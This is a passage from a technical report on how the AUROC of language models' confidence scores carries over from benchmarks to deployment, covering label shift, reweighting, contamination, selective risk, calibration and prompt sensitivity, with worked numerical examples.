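AUROC does not change with the share of correct answers as long as the distribution of confidence values stays the same among correct answers and among wrong answers. The six answers in the earlier worked example, four correct and two wrong, had an AUROC of .69. If each wrong answer occurred three times with the same confidence, accuracy would fall from 67% to 40%. But the number of pairs would triple from 8 to 24 and the credit would triple from 5.5 to 16.5, so the AUROC would still be .69.

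Statisticians call this label shift. *Transfer Learning under Group-Label Shift* (Cheng, Maity and colleagues, 2025) contrasts it with covariate shift, in which the mix of features changes but the probability of each outcome given the features stays the same.

An evaluator can create label shift deliberately by keeping all the wrong answers but only a random half of the correct ones, and the AUROC will stay the same on average. Label shift is less likely to describe a move from a benchmark to a deployment, because whatever makes more answers wrong will often change the model's confidence too. In the example with two question types, 66% of the correct answers have a confidence of 95 when the types are equally common, but only 32% do when type A makes up a fifth of the questions.

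Stern draws a similar distinction in medicine. The AUROC of a diagnostic test does not depend on how common the disease is, because the test's results in patients and in healthy people are separate distributions. The AUROC of a risk score can change with the population, because both distributions come from the spread of risk in that population. A model's confidence resembles a risk score in this respect.

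The choice of assumption can make a large difference. Suppose a developer with the half-and-half benchmark learns only that accuracy in deployment is 59% instead of 72.5%. If correct answers and wrong answers each have the same confidence distribution as before, the AUROC is still .78. If accuracy at each confidence value is the same as before, the question mix must have moved to 20% type A, and the AUROC is .65. *Transportability of Prognostic Markers* (2025) includes code for applying a medical marker to a new population under either assumption, which users must specify.

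In this example, the developer could tell the two cases apart without grading any answers, by checking how many deployed answers have a confidence of 95. The share would be 42% if the confidence distributions were fixed and 20% if the question mix had changed.

### Reweighting the benchmark

If the question mix changes, a developer can sometimes estimate the new AUROC from the benchmark answers by giving more weight to the kinds of question that are more common in deployment. *Estimating the area under the ROC curve when transporting a prediction model* (Li, Gatsonis and colleagues, 2022) developed such methods for medicine and used them to estimate the AUROC of a lung cancer risk model, built on data from a screening trial, in a nationally representative sample. *Interpretable meta-analysis of model or marker performance* (Steingrimsson, Wen and colleagues, 2024) extended the methods to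 combine several studies.

The methods need two conditions. Adapted to language models, they are:

- **Similar behaviour given the measured features.** Among questions with the same measured features, such as topic and length, correctness and confidence follow the same pattern in deployment as in the benchmark.
- **Coverage of every deployed kind.** Every combination of features that occurs in deployment can also occur in the benchmark.

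The first condition is more demanding for language models than in medicine. A medical risk score is calculated from the patient's measured features, so patients with the same features have the same score, and statisticians only need to assume that those patients' outcomes follow the same pattern. A language model's confidence depends on the full wording of the question, which a label such as "billing, short" does not capture. The developer must either assume that confidence also follows the same pattern or include the confidence value among the features.

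The weighted formula compares every correct benchmark answer *i* with every wrong benchmark answer *j*:

AUROC in deployment = Σ *w*ᵢ*w*ⱼ*K*(*c*ᵢ, *c*ⱼ) ÷ Σ *w*ᵢ*w*ⱼ

- *c*ᵢ and *c*ⱼ are the confidence values of the two answers.
- *K* is the credit for the pair: 1 if *c*ᵢ is higher than *c*ⱼ, ½ if they are equal and 0 if it is lower.
- *w*ᵢ and *w*ⱼ are the weights of the two questions. Each weight is the share of that kind of question in deployment divided by its share in the benchmark.
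- Σ means the sum over all pairs of a correct and a wrong answer.

To estimate the AUROC for a deployment with 20% type A and 80% type B, the developer gives each type A question in the half-and-half benchmark a weight of .2 ÷ .5 = .4, and each type B question a weight of .8 ÷ .5 = 1.6. The weight of a pair is the product of its two weights:

| Correct / wrong | Pairs | Weight per pair | Total weight | Credit |
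|---|---|---|---|---|
| A / A | 475 | .16 | 76 | 38 |
| A / B | 4,750 | .64 | 3,040 | 3,040 |
| B / A | 250 | .64 | 160 | 0 |
| B / B | 2,500 | 2.56 | 6,400 | 3,200 |

The credit adds up to 6,278 and the weights to 9,676, which gives .65, the same as a direct calculation on the new mix.

The calculation here adds half credit for ties to the formula that Steingrimsson and colleagues printed in 2024, which counts only pairs where the first score is strictly higher. Their formula would give .31 here because so many of the pairs are ties.

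To find the weights, the developer needs a sample of real questions sorted into types, but not the correct answers. If there are too many features for simple types, the developer can train a classifier to distinguish deployment questions from benchmark questions, then weight each benchmark question by its estimated odds of coming from deployment. *Semi-supervised Transfer Learning for Evaluation of Model Classification Performance* (2022) warns that reweighting can perform poorly when the estimated weights are inaccurate. *An Estimand-Focused Approach for AUC Generalization and Cross-Study Benchmarking* (Liu, Mao and Wang, 2025) presents a version that needs only summary information about the target population. A company that cannot share its questions could use this version if it can disclose, for example, that 30% of them are about billing.

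Reweighting also makes the shortage of errors worse. Suppose a type makes up 2% of a 1,500-question benchmark and 40% of the deployed questions. Each of its 30 benchmark questions then has a weight of 20. If the model is 92% accurate on them, it makes only two or three errors, and the estimate for the deployment depends heavily on the model's confidence in those few answers.

### Estimates that use the deployed questions

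In the outcome-model method, the developer uses the graded benchmark answers to estimate the chance that an answer is correct, given its features, and then runs the model on ungraded questions from the deployment. Each deployment answer counts partly as correct and partly as wrong, according to its estimated chance of being correct. With 100 questions in the 20/80 mix, the 20 type A answers each count as .95 correct and .05 wrong, for totals of 19 and 1. The 80 type B answers each count as half correct and half wrong, for totals of 40 and 40. Computing AUROC from these fractional counts again gives .65.

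This method does not need weights, and it uses the confidence values the model gives in deployment. But it needs accurate predictions of correctness, and it can go wrong if, for example, the developer assumes accuracy falls steadily with question length when it really drops suddenly.

The doubly robust method combines the two approaches. It adds the sum from the weighted benchmark pairs to the sum from the outcome model, then subtracts a third sum, which uses the weighted benchmark answers with the outcome model's predictions in place of their known results. If the predictions are right, the first and third sums cancel on average, leaving the outcome-model estimate. If the weights are right but the predictions are wrong, the second and third cancel instead, leaving the weighted estimate. The method therefore approaches the true AUROC as the data grow if either the weights or the predictions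 are right.

None of the three methods helps if the developer has not measured an important feature. Suppose the deployed type A questions concern a company's internal rules, and the model gets only 50% of them right while giving them a confidence of 95. The true AUROC is then .50 for any mix of the two types, but all three methods would still give .65 for the 20/80 mix. Without graded answers from the deployment, nobody can test whether the first condition holds.

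A sensitivity analysis shows how much the estimated AUROC would change if the model's odds of answering comparable questions correctly were different in deployment. Steingrimsson, Robertson and Dahabreh (2023), in *Sensitivity analysis for studies transporting prediction models*, multiply the odds of the outcome in the target population by a chosen factor and recalculate the model's performance. Their paper covers measures such as the Brier score, but the same adjustment works in the outcome-model estimate of AUROC. In the 20/80 example, halving the odds that an answer is correct lowers accuracy from 59% to 45% and raises the AUROC from .65 to .68. Doubling the odds raises accuracy to 73% and lowers the AUROC to .62. If the developer believes accuracy in deployment is between 45% and 73%, the AUROC should lie between .62 and .68.

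That range covers only cases where the odds change by the same factor for every type of question. It leaves out the internal rules example, where only type A gets harder, so the developer should also vary the odds for each type separately.

Another approach, from Cheng and colleagues, lets the question mix and the accuracy on each type change together. They assume that within each type, the other features, which could include confidence, keep the same distributions among correct and among wrong answers. Their method then infers the new mix and accuracies from the ungraded questions, but at least one of those features has to help distinguish correct from wrong answers within a type. In the worked example, confidence is the only other feature and never varies within a type, so the method could not detect that the model had become much less accurate on type A.

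### Where language models break the conditions

MMLU consists entirely of multiple-choice questions, but *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering* (2026) describes open-ended questions as the most common deployment setting for current models. Reweighting MMLU by topic cannot add open-ended questions, and confidence may behave differently on them. In *CritiCal* (2025), researchers had five models rate either their confidence in a particular answer or their uncertainty about the question as a whole. The confidence ratings had better calibration and a higher AUROC on multiple-choice questions, while the uncertainty ratings were better calibrated on open-ended ones. The researchers suggest that a short list of options lets a model eliminate wrong answers, which helps it judge the one it chose.

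Open questions can also have several correct answers. In *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026), the accuracy of Meta's open model Llama 3.1 70B was 48% on questions with one correct answer and 62% on questions with six. But a confidence score based on how much its answers varied in meaning fell from 61 to 45. The model had more correct answers to choose from, so its answers varied more, which lowered the score. If every answer had the average confidence for its question type, an equal mix of the two types would have an AUROC of about .43, which is worse than chance. Real scores vary within each type, so the effect would probably be smaller. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) found a similar pattern in Google's Gemma 3 12B. Questions with many valid answers made the model more uncertain about its correct answers, so they were harder to tell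 apart from its wrong ones.

Ambiguous questions can lower the AUROC by leading a model to give wrong answers with high confidence. If a user asks who won the championship in 2024 without naming the sport, a model may pick one sport and answer confidently when the user meant another. *Why Don't You Know?* found that models almost never asked for clarification, and that they were less uncertain on ambiguous questions than on questions they got wrong. Some models recognised the ambiguity better when they had to state their confidence in words or numbers.

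A developer could reweight the benchmark's questions by ambiguity, but only if it contained enough ambiguous questions and the developer could identify them. The usual confidence signals may not help much in identifying them. In *Mind the Ambiguity* (2026), the probability of the model's preferred answer separated ambiguous medical questions from clear ones with an AUROC of only .53 to .56 in one set of tests. This AUROC compares ambiguous and clear questions rather than correct and wrong answers. A classifier that used the model's internal activations separated them almost perfectly, but only developers with access to those activations can use one. The best method in *From Answers to Interpretations* (2026), which uses the possible readings of a question instead of the answers to it, averaged .63.

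Measuring ambiguity, when possible, can help predict errors. In *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026), an ambiguity signal combined with uncertainty scores predicted errors on trivia questions with an AUROC of up to .90. The paper leaves fully automatic labelling of ambiguity to future work.

MMLU's short exam questions also include none about long documents, such as a question about two conflicting clauses in a 40-page contract. The weight for such questions would be their share in deployment divided by their share in MMLU, which is zero, so the weighted formula cannot include them. Leaving them out gives the AUROC for the remaining questions only.

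Even a small share of questions missing from the benchmark can change the AUROC. For example, a deployment might have 1,000 questions, of which 900 follow the 20/80 mix and 100 are of a kind absent from the benchmark. The model answers 531 of the 900 familiar questions correctly and 369 incorrectly, with an AUROC of .65. If it gets all 100 unfamiliar questions wrong and gives those answers its highest confidence, every correct answer ranks below them, and the overall AUROC falls to .51. If it instead gives those wrong answers its lowest confidence, every correct answer ranks above them, and the AUROC rises to .72. The benchmark does not show where in this range the deployment's AUROC lies.

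### Questions the model saw in training

A model may respond differently to a benchmark question that was in its training data than to a new question on the same topic. This overlap between benchmark and training data, called contamination, can violate the first condition even when the topics and formats match exactly.

Contamination could raise or lower the AUROC. Suppose a benchmark consists of type B questions, with an AUROC of .50. If half of them leak into the training data and the model then answers them like type A questions, with 95% accuracy and a confidence of 95, the benchmark AUROC rises to .78. The AUROC in deployment, where all the questions are new, is still .50. Now suppose the benchmark has equal numbers of both types, with an AUROC of .78, and only the type B questions leak. The model then answers every question like type A, with a confidence of 95, so the AUROC falls to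 .50.

Some MMLU questions are probably contaminated. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) checked 513 of them for signs of contamination and estimated that 13.8% were contaminated. The estimate for philosophy was 66.7%, but the sample averaged only nine questions for each of the 57 subjects, so the estimates for single subjects are very rough. In a separate test of six models on 100 questions, accuracy fell by an average of 7 points when the researchers replaced direct references with indirect ones, perhaps partly because the new versions were harder to understand.

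Singh (2026), in *LeakScale*, measured the effect of exposure on accuracy more directly. He created 2,048 new programming and database tasks, each with four options. The correct option depended on a private fact that a model could not work out from the task. He trained two versions of each of two models, giving each version the private facts for a different half of the tasks. Without the relevant facts, the models were right about 25% of the time, which is chance. Exposure raised accuracy by 3.2 to 10.7 percentage points, depending on the model and the kind of task. Singh did not report confidence or AUROC.

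The evidence on confidence is limited and mixed. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) added documents to the training data of OLMo 2, an open model, and compared each with a similar document that was left out. A single exposure made the text about 2% more probable per token on average. A confidence signal based on token probabilities might therefore rise for familiar wording, although the experiment measured whole documents, not answers to questions. In *Causal Understanding by LLMs* (2025), models' confidence was no higher on questions built from text in their training data. Many of these models performed near chance, so the result may not apply to models that can answer the questions. Some models' confidence fell when the researchers paraphrased the text, although their accuracy did not change significantly.

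*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) examined calibration on questions that models might answer from memorized life expectancy tables. The models were still overconfident in the 4,188 of 8,261 responses that showed no sign of memorization, so contamination was not the only cause of the overconfidence. This result does not show how contamination affects discrimination. None of these studies measured how training exposure changes the AUROC of a model's confidence in its answers, so the size and direction of the effect are unknown.

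Developers could give a weight of zero to the questions a model had seen, but they usually don't know which ones those are. *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* (2026) cites studies in which detection methods disagreed with each other, failed on new kinds of data or could be evaded. In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025), some detection methods fell to near chance after further training on clean data. Rewording the questions is not a reliable solution either. In Singh's experiment, the gain from exposure averaged 6.28 points on paraphrased tasks and 6.33 on the originals. A developer who suspects contamination should therefore screen the model on newly written questions.

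## Why can the same AUROC go with very different error rates?

A deployment can have the same AUROC as the benchmark and still let through several times as many errors, because AUROC summarises the ranking over every possible threshold, while a deployed system uses only one.

The receiver operating characteristic curve plots one point for each threshold. The horizontal axis shows the share of wrong answers the system accepts at that threshold, and the vertical axis shows the share of correct answers it accepts. AUROC is the area under this curve, which equals the curve's average height because the horizontal axis runs from 0 to 1. *Confidence Estimation in Automatic Short Answer Grading with LLMs* (2026) therefore describes AUROC as independent of any specific operating point. An operating point is the pair of coverage and selective risk that a system gets from one threshold.

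### From keep rates to error rates

Three numbers determine an operating point: the accuracy *P*, the share of correct answers that the system keeps (*k*c), and the share of wrong answers that it keeps (*k*w). The accepted answers consist of the correct ones it keeps and the wrong ones it keeps, so

coverage = *P* × *k*c + (1 − *P*) × *k*w

selective risk = (1 − *P*) × *k*w ÷ coverage

If the confidence signal has only two levels, AUROC is ½ + (*k*c − *k*w) ÷ 2. It depends on the difference between the keep rates and not on the rates themselves. All four rules below have an AUROC of .75, and the model is right 90% of the time in each case:

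| Correct answers kept | Wrong answers kept | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% | 95% | 5.3% |
| 90% | 40% | 85% | 4.7% |
| 60% | 10% | 55% | 1.8% |
| 50% | 0% | 45% | 0% |

A company that can tolerate no errors could use only the last rule, and one that wants to automate as much as possible would prefer the first, but neither can tell from the AUROC which rule it has.

Selective risk also depends on the model's accuracy. The second rule keeps 90% of correct answers and 40% of wrong ones. On a benchmark where the model is right 90% of the time, 1,000 questions produce 900 correct answers and 100 wrong ones. The system accepts 810 correct and 40 wrong answers, so its selective risk is 40 ÷ 850, or 4.7%. If accuracy in deployment is 75% and the keep rates are the same, 1,000 questions produce 750 correct answers and 250 wrong ones, and the system accepts 675 correct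 and 100 wrong answers. The AUROC is still .75, but the selective risk is 100 ÷ 775, or 12.9%.

### Which rates stay the same

That calculation was based on the assumption that the keep rates would carry over, but a developer could just as reasonably assume that the error rates would. On the benchmark, 4.7% of the accepted answers and 40% of the withheld answers (60 out of 150) are wrong. For these rates to average out at 25% wrong overall, the system must accept 42.5% of answers.

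| Per 1,000 questions | Benchmark, 90% accuracy | 75% accuracy, same keep rates | 75% accuracy, same error rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted: correct / wrong | 810 / 40 | 675 / 100 | 405 / 20 |
| Withheld: correct / wrong | 90 / 60 | 75 / 150 | 345 / 230 |
| Coverage | 85% | 77.5% | 42.5% |
| Selective risk | 4.7% | 12.9% | 4.7% |
| AUROC | .75 | .75 | .73 |

The two versions of the deployment have almost the same AUROC but fail in different ways. In one, the share of accepted answers that are wrong nearly triples. In the other, the accepted answers are as accurate as before, but the reviewers' queue grows from 150 to 575.

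Medical statisticians face the same choice when they apply a disease marker to a population where the disease is more common. They can assume that its sensitivity and specificity stay the same, which correspond to the keep rates, or that its predictive values do, which correspond to the error rates. *Transportability of Prognostic Markers* examines both assumptions with a simple causal model, using the example of a gene variant that raises the risk of Alzheimer's disease. The model also includes other causes that every case requires and alternative causes that can take the variant's place. The predictive values stay the same if the populations differ only in how many people have the variant, whereas sensitivity and specificity stay the same only if the causes change together in a very particular way.

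In the paper's numerical example, the disease affects 10.9% of the first population and 17.6% of the second. In the first population, 30% of people with the variant develop the disease. Assuming the same predictive values in the second population gives 30% there too, while assuming the same sensitivity and specificity gives 42.9%. The true figure is 40%. The paper also reports simulations of thousands of pairs of populations under different assumptions about the causes, and no method was best in all of them.

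For a language model, the error rates would carry over if the only change were that users asked more of the questions on which the model already has low confidence. But deployed questions may also be vaguer than the benchmark's, or concern facts the model has never seen, and then both sets of rates can change. The true selective risk may not lie between the two estimates. Suppose the developer knows that accuracy is 75% on 1,000 answers and sees that the system accepts 77.5% of them. The accepted answers could include as few as 25 of the 250 wrong ones or all 250, so the selective risk could be anywhere from 3.2% to 32%. Somebody has to grade a sample of the accepted answers to narrow that range.

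### Where the threshold falls on the confidence scale

The choice of threshold matters especially for verbalized confidence because models use so little of the scale. In the MMLU atlas, the median model gave a confidence of 90 or more on 91% of questions. Cacioli therefore ran his validity screen on the same answers at several thresholds, counting confidence at or above the threshold as high. With the threshold at 50, the screen classed 24 of the 33 models as Invalid, since almost all of their wrong answers had high confidence. With it between 90 and 95, 28 or 29 were Valid. At 100 the verdicts changed again, because most correct answers counted as low confidence.

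The AUROC of each model's confidence values does not depend on the threshold a developer chooses, but the errors that get through do. A developer who set the threshold at 50, the middle of the scale, would accept nearly everything from most of these models and filter out very few errors. Raising it to 92 might produce a useful filter for the same model.

Splitting each model's answers at its median confidence does not solve the problem, because so many answers fall exactly on the median that the verdict depends on whether they count as high or low confidence. When Cacioli counted them as high, 31 of the 33 models were Valid, and when he counted them as low, 28 were Invalid. He recommends choosing one cut in advance, preferably the threshold the deployment will use, partly because trying six cuts gives a useless signal six chances to pass.

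Passing at a cut is also a low standard. Google's Gemma 3 12B was Valid at 95, which means only that its correct answers reached a confidence of 95 measurably more often than its wrong ones. This result recurred on a second sample of MMLU questions, so it is probably not a fluke. But the model's overall ranking of answers by confidence was no better than chance, with an AUROC of .505 (interval .473 to .534).

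When many answers share the same confidence value, no threshold can separate them. In *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification*, Sun, Sun and Geng (2026) counted the distinct thresholds that a confidence signal offers. They tested nine models on three sets of yes-or-no questions, which gave 25 usable combinations of model and question set. Verbalized confidence had a median of six distinct values, and in the median combination 58% of answers shared a single value. If 15% of answers have a confidence of 100 and another 58% have 95, the system can accept 15% or 73% of answers, but no share in between.

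Asking the models for three decimal places made the ranking worse in all six combinations tested. Asking ten related questions and combining the responses with a trained formula raised the median number of levels to 228, but the extra levels did not reliably reduce errors. Over the whole range of thresholds, plain verbalized confidence did better in 12 combinations and the combined score did better in 10. The paper's claim that verbalized confidence ranks answers well needs qualifying, because the researchers measured how well the scores separated the two classes of question, such as true "yes" from true "no", rather than correct answers from wrong ones.

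### Why good ranking can go with poor calibration

A model could give half its answers a confidence of 99, all of them correct, and the other half a confidence of 95, all of them wrong. Its AUROC would be 1, but its calibration would be very poor, because its average confidence would be 97 and its accuracy 50%. With a threshold of 97, the system would accept only the correct answers and make no errors. With a threshold of 90, it would accept every answer and be wrong half the time.

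Recalibrating the scores would help here. A developer could use graded answers to measure how often answers at each confidence value are correct, then replace 99 with 100 and 95 with 0. AUROC would not change, because it depends only on the order of the values. The operating points would also stay the same, but each would have a different threshold, so a developer who keeps the old threshold may accept a very different set of answers.

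This matters in practice when software rounds the scores or offers only a fixed list of thresholds. In the experiment by Sun and colleagues, most of the token-based confidence values for GPT-4o-mini were above .99, so thresholds .005 apart could hardly separate them. The researchers spread the values out with temperature scaling, a standard correction. The share of answers the system could accept at a 5% error rate rose from 0–5% to 63–75%. Exact thresholds would have shown no gain, because temperature scaling keeps the values in the same order.

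Isotonic regression, another common correction, replaces the scores with a series of steps that never go down. It does not fully preserve order, because answers with different confidence can end up with the same value. Fitted to the six answers in the first worked example, it gives 95 a value of 1, gives 90, 80 and 75 a value of .75, and gives 60 a value of 0. Two pairs in which the wrong answer had higher confidence than the right one become ties, and the AUROC rises from .69 to .81. On new answers, the merging could also lower the AUROC.

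The opposite case is the model in the first worked example that gave every answer a confidence of 67, close to its overall accuracy. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, note that such a model can have an expected calibration error close to zero. They contrast this with the Brier score, which a forecaster can minimise only by giving the true probabilities. They also checked technical reports for nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no calibration results in any of them. They meant the review as an illustration, and it may have missed some results.

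Whether methods have to sacrifice one property for the other is less clear. Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?*, built a benchmark called RMCB from 347,496 reasoning traces, the written working that a model produces before its final answer. The traces come from six open models with about 4 to 33 billion parameters, on questions in mathematics, finance, medicine, law and general reasoning. The researchers trained more than ten kinds of confidence estimator on some datasets and tested them on others. They report a persistent trade-off between AUROC and calibration:

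| Method | AUROC | Expected calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| ETTIN, which reads the trace as plain text | .672 | .160 |
| ETTIN-HGA, which also uses the order of the steps | .670 | .148 |
| GNN-SB-GCN, which links the steps in a graph | .653 | .150 |
| Verbalized confidence | .603 | .279 |

No method came first on both measures, but the numbers are weak evidence of a trade-off. ETTIN-HGA has the best calibration, and its AUROC is only .002 below the highest, while the standard deviations across the six models are .03 to .04. Its advantage in calibration error, .012, is also about as large as the spread between models. Verbalized confidence did badly on both measures. Better evidence comes from the researchers' remark that their estimators often had very poor calibration when tuned for AUROC alone. They therefore tuned for a weighted mix of AUROC and calibration. A developer who selects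 only for AUROC will probably need to recalibrate afterwards. The labels also contain some error, since another language model graded the open-ended answers.

### When errors cost more than correct answers are worth

The right threshold depends on the damage a wrong answer does. Suppose an accepted correct answer is worth 1 point, an accepted wrong answer costs *c* points, and an answer passed to a person counts as 0. An answer with probability *p* of being correct is then worth *p* − (1 − *p*)*c* on average, which is positive only if

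*p* > *c* ÷ (1 + *c*)

If an error does as much harm as a correct answer does good, the system should accept any answer that is more likely than not to be correct. If an error does 9 times as much harm, the minimum probability is .90, and at 19 times it is .95. These minimums apply to the true probability of being correct, so the developer can use them directly as confidence thresholds only if the model is well calibrated.

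The three cases from the earlier table have these total values per 1,000 questions:

| Case | AUROC | Error costs 1 | Error costs 9 | Error costs 19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark, 90% accuracy | .75 | 770 | 450 | 50 |
| 75% accuracy, same keep rates | .75 | 575 | −225 | −1,225 |
| 75% accuracy, same error rates | .73 | 385 | 225 | 25 |

When the penalty for an error is low, the second case is better than the third because it automates more. When the penalty is 9, the second case is worse than sending every question to a person, even though it has the higher AUROC.

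A system can also have an acceptable average error rate while giving answers it should have withheld. Suppose it accepts 400 answers that are 99% correct and 100 that are 80% correct. Their combined error rate is 4.8%. If each correct answer earns 1 point and each error loses 19, the first group earns 320 points and the second loses 300. A stricter threshold that withheld the second group would raise the total from 20 points to 320.

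### Risk–coverage curves

A risk–coverage curve shows the selective risk at each level of coverage as the threshold moves from strict to lenient. It lets a developer with an error limit read off how much work the system could automate. The six answers from the first worked example give only five points:

| Threshold | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|
| 95 | 17% | 0% |
| 90 | 50% | 33% |
| 80 | 67% | 25% |
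| 75 | 83% | 20% |
| 60 | 100% | 33% |

Raising the threshold does not always lower the risk. With a limit of 20%, the best threshold in this small set is 75, and raising it to 90 would increase the error rate among accepted answers. A curve also describes only the questions used to plot it. If the model's accuracy falls, the selective risk at a given coverage can rise even when the AUROC is unchanged. A developer who picks the best point on a curve and reports its error rate from the same answers will tend to underestimate the error rate on new ones. Some methods set the threshold with a statistical guarantee, but they need graded answers from the intended use.

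Researchers often summarize the curve by the area under it (AURC), where lower is better. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) computes it by taking the selective risk of the most confident answer, then of the top two, the top three and so on, and averaging the results. Like AUROC, this average covers many thresholds that the deployment will never use. The calculation also assumes that no two answers have the same confidence, which is rarely true of verbalized confidence.

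AURC also gives too much weight to errors near the top of the ranking. The most confident answer is in every group that AURC averages over, and it makes up a large part of the smallest groups. In a ranking of 1,000 answers, an error in first place adds about 11 times as much to AURC as an error in 500th place. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) gives an example in which AURC improves although both AUROC and accuracy get worse. The paper proposes dividing the number of accepted errors by the total number of questions instead of the number accepted. An error in first place then adds about twice as much as one in 500th place, and the new area can be calculated directly from AUROC and accuracy. Whichever area a paper reports, a developer should still read the curve at the coverage or error limit that applies.

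### The Behavioral Alignment Score

Another approach puts the cost of errors into the metric itself. Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *BAS*, start from the same choice between answering and abstaining. For a threshold *t* between 0 and 1, they set the cost of an error at *t* ÷ (1 − *t*), which makes *t* exactly the probability above which answering pays. A model with stated confidence *s* answers at every threshold up to *s* and abstains above it. Adding up the gains and losses over all thresholds, with equal weight for each, gives the score for one answer:

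- *s* if the answer is correct
- *s* + ln(1 − *s*) if it is wrong

The Behavioral Alignment Score (BAS) is the average of the scores for all answers. A wrong answer scores −.19 at a confidence of .50, −1.40 at .90 and −3.62 at .99. A model's expected score is highest when its confidence equals its true probability of being correct.

Unlike AUROC, BAS depends on how high the confidence values are. In one of the paper's small examples, two models rank the same six answers in the same order, so both have an AUROC of .67. The first gives its most confident wrong answer a confidence of .90 and has a BAS of .07, while the second gives that answer .99 and has a BAS of −.28. Among real models, Llama 3.3 and Mistral's medium-sized model had nearly the same calibration error (68.1% and 68.8%) on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, and their AURCs were within .01 of each other. Llama's BAS was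 much lower (−2.97, compared with −1.26 for Mistral) because Llama gave more of its wrong answers a confidence close to 1.

The equal weighting is hard to justify for a particular deployment. Half of the thresholds are below .50, where the penalty for an error is smaller than the reward for a correct answer, and few companies would say that of a medical or legal system. Wu and colleagues provide a version with adjustable weights, but the developer has to choose them, and the choice can matter a great deal. Giving more weight to high thresholds lowered GPT-4o's score on a set of mathematics problems from −5.06 to −13.61.

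A few very confident errors can also dominate the score. An error at a confidence of exactly 1 would score minus infinity, so the researchers cap confidence at .9999, which limits the loss to about 8.2 points. A cap of .99 would limit it to 3.6. For models that often state 100% confidence, the score therefore depends partly on the choice of cap. In the researchers' experiments, BAS was closely correlated with log loss, an older score that penalises confident errors in a similar way.

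BAS can also be low because of a fault that recalibration would fix. Isotonic regression, fitted on 1,000 separate questions, reduced five models' calibration errors on SimpleQA from 61–89% to 6% or less. Llama's BAS rose from −2.97 to .02. But Llama was right on only 19% of these questions, and a model that gave every answer a confidence of .19 would also score about .02. Llama's recalibrated confidence no longer led to heavily penalized errors, but it was hardly more useful than a constant. A developer who already knows the penalty for an error can more simply calculate the total value at the planned threshold, as in the table above.

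### What AUROC is still good for

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider AUROC less useful for deployment than calibration. They are right about setting a threshold, because AUROC doesn't show how often answers given with a confidence of 90 are correct. But at the screening stage, the developer usually hasn't chosen a threshold and may not know how harmful errors will be. The developer can still use AUROC to compare candidate models, then correct the chosen model's confidence scale later.

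AUROC can also rule out a target. The curve never goes down as the threshold becomes more lenient, so if some threshold keeps a share *k*c of correct answers and *k*w of wrong ones, the area under the curve must be at least

*k*c × (1 − *k*w)

A company that wants to keep 90% of correct answers and only 10% of wrong ones needs a model with an AUROC of at least .81. If a model's true AUROC on the relevant questions is .70, no threshold can meet that target, and recalibration that preserves the order of the confidence scores will not help. A model with an AUROC of .85 might meet it, but the company would have to check the shares of correct and wrong answers kept at different thresholds.

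## Does a result survive a change of prompt, answer format or parser?

The same model can get a different AUROC on the same questions if the prompt, the parser or the grader changes. The developer's prompt specifies the format in which the model should report its confidence. The parser is software that extracts the answer and the confidence value from the model's response, and the grader (a person, a program or another language model) decides whether the answer is correct.

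### Twenty models under two formats

Twenty models took both the battery, where they chose to keep or withdraw each answer, and MMLU, where they gave a confidence from 0 to 100. Cacioli found that a model's result on one did not predict its result on the other. He measured how strongly each model's keep-or-withdraw choices tracked correctness and compared this with its MMLU AUROC. The rank correlation was −.07 for the atlas questions and +.07 for the separate sample of 500 MMLU questions. Six models show the largest reversals:

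| Model | Keep or withdraw, battery | AUROC of 0 to 100 confidence, MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Invalid: withdrew 95% of its correct answers | .769 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Indeterminate: kept 96% of its errors | .765 |
| Qwen3 Next 80B Thinking | Indeterminate: kept 96% of its errors | .745 |
| Gemma 3 27B | Valid | .565 |
| Gemma 3 12B | Valid | .505 |
| Gemma 3 1B | Valid | .498 |

A developer who relied on the battery would have rejected R1, which is in the top third of the atlas, and accepted Gemma 3 12B, whose stated confidence on MMLU is no better than chance.

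The correlation of −.07 is imprecise because it comes from only 20 models, and its 95% interval runs from about −.5 to .4. Most models also made few errors on the battery, which makes their scores there noisy and pulls the correlation toward zero. The two results could therefore still be moderately related. But the two MMLU samples, which used the same prompt, had a correlation of .88, so changing the questions within MMLU lowered the correlation far less.

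The comparison cannot show that the format caused the reversals, because the questions changed too, from the battery's two-choice questions to MMLU's exam questions. To isolate the format, a researcher would have to give each model the same questions in both formats.

The battery includes a partial test of this kind, because the models' bets are a second confidence signal for the same answers. R1 kept only 24 of its 452 answers but bet on 177 of the 452. It bet on 40% of the answers it withdrew and 25% of those it kept, whereas a model that used both choices to express confidence would bet more often on the answers it kept. R1 may not have treated withdrawing an answer as a sign of doubt. It both withdrew and bet on 37% of its correct answers, and the next highest rate among the models was 17%.

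AUROC can also change when the prompt and settings stay the same. Cacioli reran GLM-5 after three months. Of the 598 questions covered by both runs, 98.5% were scored the same way (correct or incorrect) each time, but the confidence values correlated at only .71, and the AUROC rose from .697 to .759. GLM-5 made fewer than 40 errors in each run. A difference of .06 between two prompts, measured on one model with that few errors, is therefore weak evidence that the prompt matters, but the reversals in the table are much larger.

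### Changing only the prompt

In *On Verbalized Confidence Scores for LLMs*, Yang, Tsai and Yamada (2024) tested 11 models on 10 question sets with 17 prompting methods. Some prompts asked for a percentage, some for a decimal between 0 and 1, and some for one of five letter grades. They concluded that the reliability of stated confidence depends strongly on how the prompt asks for it, and suggested that differences between prompts explain why earlier studies disagreed about calibration. One of those studies, *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (2023), found that most confidence values lay between 80 and 100, often in multiples of 5, and that many answers given a confidence of 100 were wrong.

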